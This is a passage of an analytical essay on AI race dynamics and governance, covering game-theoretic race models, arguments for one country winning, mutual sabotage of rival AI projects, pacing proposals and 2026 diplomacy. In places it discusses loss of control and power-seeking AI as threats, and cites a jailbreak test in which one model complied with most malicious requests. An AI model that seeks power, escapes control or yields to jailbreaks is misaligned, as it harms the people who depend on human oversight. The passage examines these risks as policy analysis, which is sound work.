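A state must also be willing to carry out its threat. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of pollution in the Great Lakes. Canada can credibly threaten to stop its clean-up if the United States stops, because cleaning up is worthwhile for Canada only if the United States does it too. Such threats become less credible when many countries are involved, because the others would hurt themselves by abandoning a shared good to punish one defector. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries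 went ahead without it.

The commitment problem also affects promises to share. A leading state might offer its rival a third of the future gains from AI if the rival stops racing now. But once the leader has the technology, the rival will have nothing left to bargain with, and a rival that foresees this will keep racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain that does not rely on one distant promise. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself as long as each side would lose more than it would gain by ending the exchange. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

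### Models in which competitors choose their own risk

In the model of two states, the danger of racing is fixed, but in practice competitors decide how careful to be. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, cites the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, whose designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team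 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each team sets its safety level s by weighing two effects of cutting it by a small amount ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1 and enmity at its highest, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers those chances to zero and 60%.

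Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that finds itself slightly ahead cuts safety to stay there. But this result assumes that the highest score always wins. If a small lead improved the odds only slightly, publishing capabilities could be safer than letting each team know only its own, because teams that were far apart would see less point in competing. Unlike governments, the teams in the model also cannot wait or negotiate.

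Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add the option of waiting. In their model, two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology at a pace that depends on chance. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or do nothing. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology is perfectly safe only at the top level of knowledge. Their historical example of the trade-off is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without consulting him if the Soviet Union invaded. This allowed them to respond even if communications broke down, but Eisenhower knew that a foolish act by a subordinate might start a war.

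Their main result is that safety research can raise the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity between a leading state and a trailing one, both deploy the most powerful version of the technology at every stage if each deployment carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the trailing state can hold off, and above 20% the leader can too. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states might then deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest it could happen with fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough.

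The simpler model of two states gives a similar result. If p is 7% and each state trusts the other to hold back, there is no danger. Research that lowers p to 5% turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and the chance of catastrophe rises to 8%. But if mistrust had already led them to race, the same research would have lowered the chance from 10% to 8%. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because the states then deploy their most powerful technology anyway.

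Stafford and colleagues assume that a shared disaster is worse for each state than losing, that each state can see how much the other knows, and that research advances at a fixed average rate whatever the states spend. Where several outcomes are stable, they look at the one with the least risk, so their figures describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can. The result holds when they add more states or remove the perfectly safe level. Their values for enmity and risk are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a real AI race. The model gives researchers a reason to ask who will use a partial safety improvement and for what, but Stafford and colleagues do not think it shows that safety research is generally harmful.

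They also find that a state that trails can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. A trailing state will gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a fair chance of success, whereas a state that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little hope of success, it waits, and a clear lead is safer than a close race. The argument that one country should win the race for advanced AI therefore depends partly on how its rival would react to losing.

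### AI safety as a global public good

In September 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that this description helps explain why companies and governments spend too little on safety. A company bears the full cost of its precautions but captures only part of the benefit, and countries can free-ride on one another. The paper also applies Olson's idea of a privileged group, and suggests that great powers might supply some safety for everyone while pursuing their own interests, though acting separately could also speed up the AI race.

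Blomquist and colleagues rightly distinguish the good itself, a low risk of disaster, from the resources needed to provide it, such as computers, money and skilled researchers, which are scarce and not open to all. They are less convincing when they extend the idea of a shared good to things like a fair distribution of the capacity to develop AI. That may be a worthy aim, but a country's data centres are not open to all, and governments disagree about what would be fair. Anomaly's complaint about Barrett applies here too.

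A more serious gap is that the paper's account of how to supply AI safety covers aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts but leaves out mutual restraint and coordination. The paper mentions the prisoner's dilemma only briefly. If the main danger comes from states racing each other, funding more research will not remove it and under some conditions could make it worse. The paper also puts common standards for assessing safety under aggregate efforts, but they are closer to a coordination problem and so probably easier to agree on than it implies.

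Treating AI safety as a shared responsibility has two political drawbacks. The few companies and governments that create most of the danger may feel less responsible for it, and developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their growth, as many suspected emissions limits would. Neither drawback undermines the economic argument, but both are reasons to specify who should pay.

Safety research and capability research overlap. Some safety work, such as incident reports, test protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content, adds little to what a system can do. Other safety work adds a good deal. Making a system more reliable also makes it more useful, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, may help engineers build stronger models as well as oversee them. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals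 people intend, can have the same effect. A company may also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work.

This overlap encourages funding but discourages sharing. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for research that makes their products more reliable, so less of it depends on public money. But they also have a reason to keep the results secret, and a government that worries about relative gains will not want its rival to have them. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries or disclosing the principles of a method without its sensitive details. That might work for some methods, but a capable rival may be able to reconstruct the details from the principles.

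During the Cold War, according to Trager, the United States shared with the Soviet Union a kind of lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The lock did not make Soviet bombs more powerful, so the United States could share it without much weakening its own position. American and Chinese laboratories could exchange test protocols and accident reports for much the same reason. They will be far more reluctant to exchange alignment methods that also make a model more capable.

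## The argument that one country should win the race for advanced AI

A government can also claim that it serves humanity by pursuing its own advantage. In the case of AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon.
2. The first country to do so will gain a large and lasting advantage over the others.
3. Our country would use that advantage better than its rival would.
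4. Racing raises our chance of coming first by enough to outweigh the danger it adds.

If all four are true, our country should race for everyone's sake. "Our country" is usually the United States. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 federal actions with the express goal of "winning" (Scott, *Beyond the Space Race*). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

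They say a country might race because winning would benefit it, or because its victory would be much better for the world. They mainly attack the self-interested argument, which needs weaker assumptions, and hold that their objections also defeat the moral one. In their reconstruction, supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-state model when the danger is low.

A Chinese official could make the same argument about China. If each government accepts the argument for its own country, both will race, although at most one can be right about which country would use the advantage better. An impartial reader therefore has to replace "our country" with the country's name and ask whether the premises still hold.

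### Whether someone will build superintelligence soon

The best evidence that superintelligence is near is that AI now does much of the work of building its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly for this reason. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

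Experts also expect advanced AI sooner than they once did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that many experts now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, within a decade.

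The main objection is that this argument assumes someone will build superintelligence, when building it is a choice. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American decisions largely determine when superintelligence first appears. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies could carry on from around half a year behind, but they would probably slow down too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that these companies keep up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped building stronger models, Chinese companies would have no new ones to copy.

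Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for a safety treaty between the two countries fanciful in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the best-known statement of the case for racing. He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that falling months behind could leave them behind for good. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the superpowers kept thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built some more gained little. When a technology is changing fast, a country that cheats might overtake everyone. This is a serious objection to a treaty, but it assumes that a short lead would be decisive.

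### Whether the first country would gain a lasting advantage

Writers on this subject often use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Aschenbrenner supports the idea with the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

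Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead, which was China's average lag in AI from 2023 to 2025, would equal about six years. He also thinks better sensors could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could disable its nuclear forces.

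Rendall and colleagues record several doubts about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Fearon and others also point out that new weapons, such as drones that could sink submarines, would still have to be procured and produced, however brilliant their design. Rendall and colleagues do not think these doubts are conclusive. Nobody can say in detail what superintelligence could do, and they reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable.

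Espionage is a more practical problem for a leading country. Some analysts think it would make any lead short-lived, and much of what Aschenbrenner says supports them. In 2024 he considered security at American laboratories so poor that China could easily steal their methods, since a spy could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. He concluded that the laboratories needed much better security. Two years later, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were still close behind because they smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and used fraudulent accounts to copy American models.

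There may also be no point at which one country has won. Scott says that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit, while AI progress is continuous and an early lead may not last. Anthropic, which wants democracies to stay ahead, agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If the contest has no end, coming second is less serious because that country can still catch up.

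The more the argument relies on the winner's restraint, the harder it is to show that the victory would last. A country could make a brief lead permanent by using it at once to disarm its rivals, but its willingness to do so would make it a worse candidate for benevolent winner. If it refused, it might lose its lead within a few years.

### Whether rivals would allow a winner

The race argument also depends on rivals letting the leader finish, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues they would not do. If a state lost control of its superintelligence, every other state would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly degrading its training, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The paper argues that because every state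 can foresee this, none will dare make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

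The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, but here a state would have to strike first, over a training run whose importance its own experts might dispute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can monitor the other's projects well enough and disable them. But a government could hide a project or spread it over many sites, and a backup copy of a model would survive the loss of a data centre.

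Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. They cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably would not work. An example in *Superintelligence Strategy* itself is also evidence against the theory. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it, even though China had no bomb with which to retaliate. China tested one in 1964.

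Still, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. So the threat of sabotage probably isn't reliable enough to prevent a race, but sabotage might still be likely enough to create a danger of war during one. This weakens both the theory of deterrence and the argument for racing, which has to count the danger of war and the chance that an attack destroys the lead.

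### Whether one country would use the advantage better

Aschenbrenner defends this premise by arguing that democracies can find and correct their mistakes. This matters to him because he doesn't know which values, American or otherwise, are right. He also argues that dictatorships have always ended, partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders, but that a dictator whose robots always obeyed could rule indefinitely. Anthropic likewise argues that the need for human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule and that AI may remove this need. It cites automated surveillance in Xinjiang as an early example.

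Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse by customers and are weak evidence about which country would be better at controlling superintelligence. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell AI models, so it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

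One objection is that how a state treats its own citizens is a poor guide to how it treats foreigners. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states should be judged by whether they are aggressive, and that being autocratic does not make them so. This is partly right, since someone in Nigeria has more reason to care about a country's record of invasions and coercion than about its elections. But a state that no longer fears resistance at home may also become harder to restrain abroad.

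The advantage might also change the country that wins it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner trusts institutions to correct mistakes, but those institutions work because no one holds overwhelming power, and he himself calls the temptation to use such power terrible. Private companies are another danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports an essay in which Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the expertise and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

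Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and leave China's internal affairs alone, and in return China would accept limits on the technology. This plan faces the commitment problem, and it also depends on the American government wanting such a deal. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response he expected.

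### Whether racing does more good than harm

The strongest reason to want a lead is that the leader can use the extra time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point and still come first, while one two months ahead has no time to spare. Aschenbrenner calls this cashing in part of the lead. Amodei made the same calculation in an interview with ChinaTalk, and added that in an even race a country would have to fear both that its rival's systems were unsafe and that the rival would dominate it. By this reasoning, a lead of about six months is too small, because a six-month stop would use up nearly all of it. Anthropic wants to extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months.

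Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing. The simplest is that a country might lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A government that feared for its deterrent might let AI decide whether to launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A conflict is already likely over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not fight a war to prevent it.

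Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger, because it could end in human extinction. Racing leaves less time for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The less cautious of the two countries could decide the outcome for both.

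These dangers matter less if a race is already under way, because one country could not then avoid them by holding back. Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is such a race. They say that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those who promote it work in the technology industry, which stands to gain from it. If the United States races in response to this story, it could provoke the Chinese effort it meant to defeat.

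Anthropic disagrees, and says that Beijing is highly motivated to lead in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can spend heavily on useful AI without aiming at superintelligence. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, but China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which would make a secret push for superintelligence difficult. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognised the importance of AGI, so he did not think they were racing either. He expected them to start as AI became more impressive, regardless of what America did. His critics think American restraint could still affect whether China races, and nobody has good evidence either way.

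### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei takes a middle position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks companies now have to slow down. He proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of all frontier AI development.

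In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) describes a system in which companies would assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, since someone could steal it, or it could go wrong, before its release. A government agency could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would have the kind of access employees have, as bank supervisors do. To set the overall pace, Amodei prefers to stop models that pass a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He favours this over a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh considers the result close to a licence to train.

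The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now, as The Straits Times reports, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

If six more generations of models separate today's systems from superintelligence, waits of 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. But the longer waits could still use up the whole American lead if China did not slow down too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways of holding China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable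 precautions. Those other ways of holding China back matter more for the longer waits, since a lead of half a year would not cover them.

Critics mostly say the plan does too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50, and that the driver has to stop. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race whose pace he wants to set. Legislation would partly meet Karpf's objection, since an agency would then decide. Until Congress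 acts, Anthropic sets its own limit, and the wait it chose is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends.

### What an impartial reader would have to believe

Rough numbers show how much each premise has to support. Let a catastrophe such as human extinction count as a loss of 100. Let a win by the better country count as no loss, and likewise a race that gives nobody a lasting advantage. Suppose that racing lowers the chance that the worse country comes first by 20 percentage points. The added risk of catastrophe must then stay below a limit that depends on two other judgements:

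| Chance that coming first brings a lasting advantage | Loss if the worse country gets it | Most risk of catastrophe that racing may add |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9 points |
| 50% | 50 | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 2 points |
| 20% | 10 | 0.4 points |

Accepting the argument for racing requires only moderate confidence that superintelligence is coming soon, because if it is not, most of the benefit and most of the danger of racing disappear. The winner must also be at least fairly likely to gain a lasting advantage, because halving that probability halves the added risk that racing can justify.

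The reader would have to believe much more strongly that one country would use the advantage better. A loss of 50 means domination by the worse country would be half as bad as extinction. Someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule from China and a return to normal politics from the United States might accept that figure. But about 6.5 billion people live in neither country, and many of them may see less difference between the two.

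The argument requires the most confidence in its premise about racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. If racing added 10 percentage points of risk, even a reader who accepted the loss of 50 would need to be certain of a lasting advantage for racing to break even.

The calculation changes if a lead makes catastrophe less likely, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope. A reader could then favour an American lead without a strong view of China, but only if confident that the leader would use its lead to work on safety and that its rival would not speed up in response. A wait of 14 days is slight evidence that the leader would do so, and how the rival would respond is largely guesswork. The argument therefore gives an impartial reader some reason to want the more careful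 country to keep its lead and use much of it for caution, but little reason to want that country to drop precautions to go faster.

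## What governments have chosen in AI diplomacy

Almost every government says that AI should benefit people everywhere and stay under human control. Saying so requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how a government weighs the common interest against its own. A government shows this better by what it gives up, whether income, freedom of action or a lead over a rival. In 2026 governments mostly proposed arrangements that would require others to make the sacrifices.

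### American controls on chips

The United States has given up a good deal of income to keep advanced chips from China. Since October 2022, it has required companies to get a licence before exporting to China AI chips above certain performance levels or the machines for making them. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory cannot simply supply China instead.

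The United States has changed its restrictions on chip sales to China several times. The Biden administration tightened them in October 2023, after the chip designer Nvidia had produced versions that fell just below the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and three months later it let sales resume. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips were among the main disputes still open after the meeting.

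Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter because of the US ban on exporting its H20 chips to China. A government that accepts such losses to slow a rival is putting relative gains ahead of absolute ones. The controls serve humanity only if an American lead in AI does, so defending them on that ground requires the same premises as the argument for racing.

The US Treasury's 25% share of the price is harder to defend on those grounds, because it does not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands. Supporters of the sales argue more convincingly that Chinese companies will have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones.

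### American opposition to new oversight bodies

The United States has been much less willing to accept limits on itself. Before it hosted a meeting of ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said that Washington would press the others not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that this was an argument about procedure, since Washington opposed institutions that might write any rules at all instead of proposing rules it preferred. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

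The outcome was close to the American position. The ministers' statement of 2 September (G20, 2026) urges each government to make its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though it leaves room for talks between countries. It also affirms that consumers in a competitive free market will decide which AI models best meet their needs.

The ministers also agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which advise governments to rely on existing rules where possible, to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider what people lose when a technology arrives late. Cooperation between countries is to be voluntary. Neither document mentions the danger of losing control of AI. Both promise benefits to "all our peoples", which means the members' own populations rather than humanity.

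Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the G20 statement, because it only confirms a freedom that every state already had. It also doesn't rule out a treaty, since a sovereign state can consent to one. But Stan notes that governments cite G20 language when they act at home, and a government that wants to refuse a treaty can now quote the statement.

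G20 texts also depend heavily on which country holds the presidency. A year earlier, under South Africa, a G20 meeting had stressed shared computing infrastructure, accessible data, training and funding. The other members' interests hardly changed between the two texts, so their agreement to either is weak evidence of what they want.

At home, Washington has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. They signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed human ability. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. People in other countries may benefit, since they use these companies' models too. But a company can abandon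 its commitments, and foreign governments have no say in what the auditors look for.

### China's support for the United Nations

China wants more international governance than the United States does, at least in principle. At the North Carolina meeting, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, said the UN should be the main channel for setting relevant AI standards. Jiang also called for countries to share research results and technical experience and to keep AI open-source, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. China has separately promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.

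China would give up little by working through the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, many developing countries want the access to technology that China says it favours. Sharing research also helps the country that is behind. Chinese companies contribute more by releasing open models, because they give up some income and expose their work to competitors, though they gain users abroad.

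China nevertheless accepted the G20's sentence on national sovereignty, though it could have refused. At about the same time, it accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports. China's support for national sovereignty is consistent with its support for the UN. It wants the UN to write standards that states adopt by consent, and it does not want outsiders inspecting its laboratories. Both the UN and the principle of sovereignty protect China from rules that the United States and its allies might write without it.

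China objects to American export controls on chips, but when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They cited security, and they also had an interest in building up Chinese chipmakers. China was willing to give up some computing power for more freedom of action later, so catching up as fast as possible was not its only aim.

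### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. The evidence for what they agreed on varies considerably in quality.

| Meeting | Reported agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | White House statements |
| Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | White House statements |
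| Shenzhen | Some joint guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks, which gave no details |
| Shenzhen | AI should always stay under human control | The Chinese government's account |
| Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary |

The September commitments are the firmest. The White House's list of them includes the channel for incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026), and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the planned dialogue. But even these commitments are known only from the US government's account, since Beijing did not immediately comment (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

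The military commitment would matter most, but the evidence for it is the weakest. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written summaries.

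Neither side can easily hold the other to a promise that only one official has described. The wording is also loose, since "involved" covers both an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a machine-generated list of targets and one who spends an hour checking it.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on measures that require little sacrifice. A channel for incidents is mainly a coordination problem, because each side gains if the other can quickly explain that an alarming event was an accident, and neither has to give up any capability. Mutual restraint is much harder, and neither government has accepted a limit on training AI systems. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position, though it sounds more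 generous, also suits China, which would gain more from a limit that kept the leading country from pulling further ahead.

### The Norway-Finland call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN members to build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

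Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, explained the motive by comparing AI with arms manufacturing. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported his remarks a few days before the call.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the first version. The countries included Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Others could still sign, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

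The signatories would bear little of the cost of what they propose. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI computing power, and the signatories share the rest with every other country. If mandatory testing cost developers $100 million a year, divided in proportion to their computing power, companies in the signatory countries would pay less than $18 million. The United Arab Emirates has more at stake than most signatories, because it develops its own models and is building very large data centres with American partners. But the governments committed only to "explore" a new institution, which would cost each of them little.

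Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye also belong to the G20, whose ministers had called for national sovereignty less than three weeks earlier. The two texts do not strictly conflict, because states would join any new institution by consent. But the G20 text encourages governments to make their own rules, while the other calls for work towards common ones. Neither is binding, which makes it easier to sign both.

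These governments also depend on the technology that worries them. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, the states that control foreign frontier systems can cut off governments that adopt them, but governments that limit adoption may fall behind economically and militarily. AMC Insights suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own competitive models.

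Norway is trying several approaches at once. In May 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. According to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, the 14 members include four other signatories of the call: Finland, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In the *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026), the two countries said they would explore working together on frontier models designed for safety from the start. If they built such models, their own companies would have to pay for the tests that both governments want. Continuing to support the rules would then be much better evidence that they care about the common interest than a signature is now.

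The call and the White House accord have more in common than the diplomacy suggests, since both would have outsiders check what AI companies do. They disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to require these checks and whether foreigners should have a say. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, Finland, other governments and several large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' promises matter more here than Finland's because the companies have the models.

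### Britain's Manchester Compact

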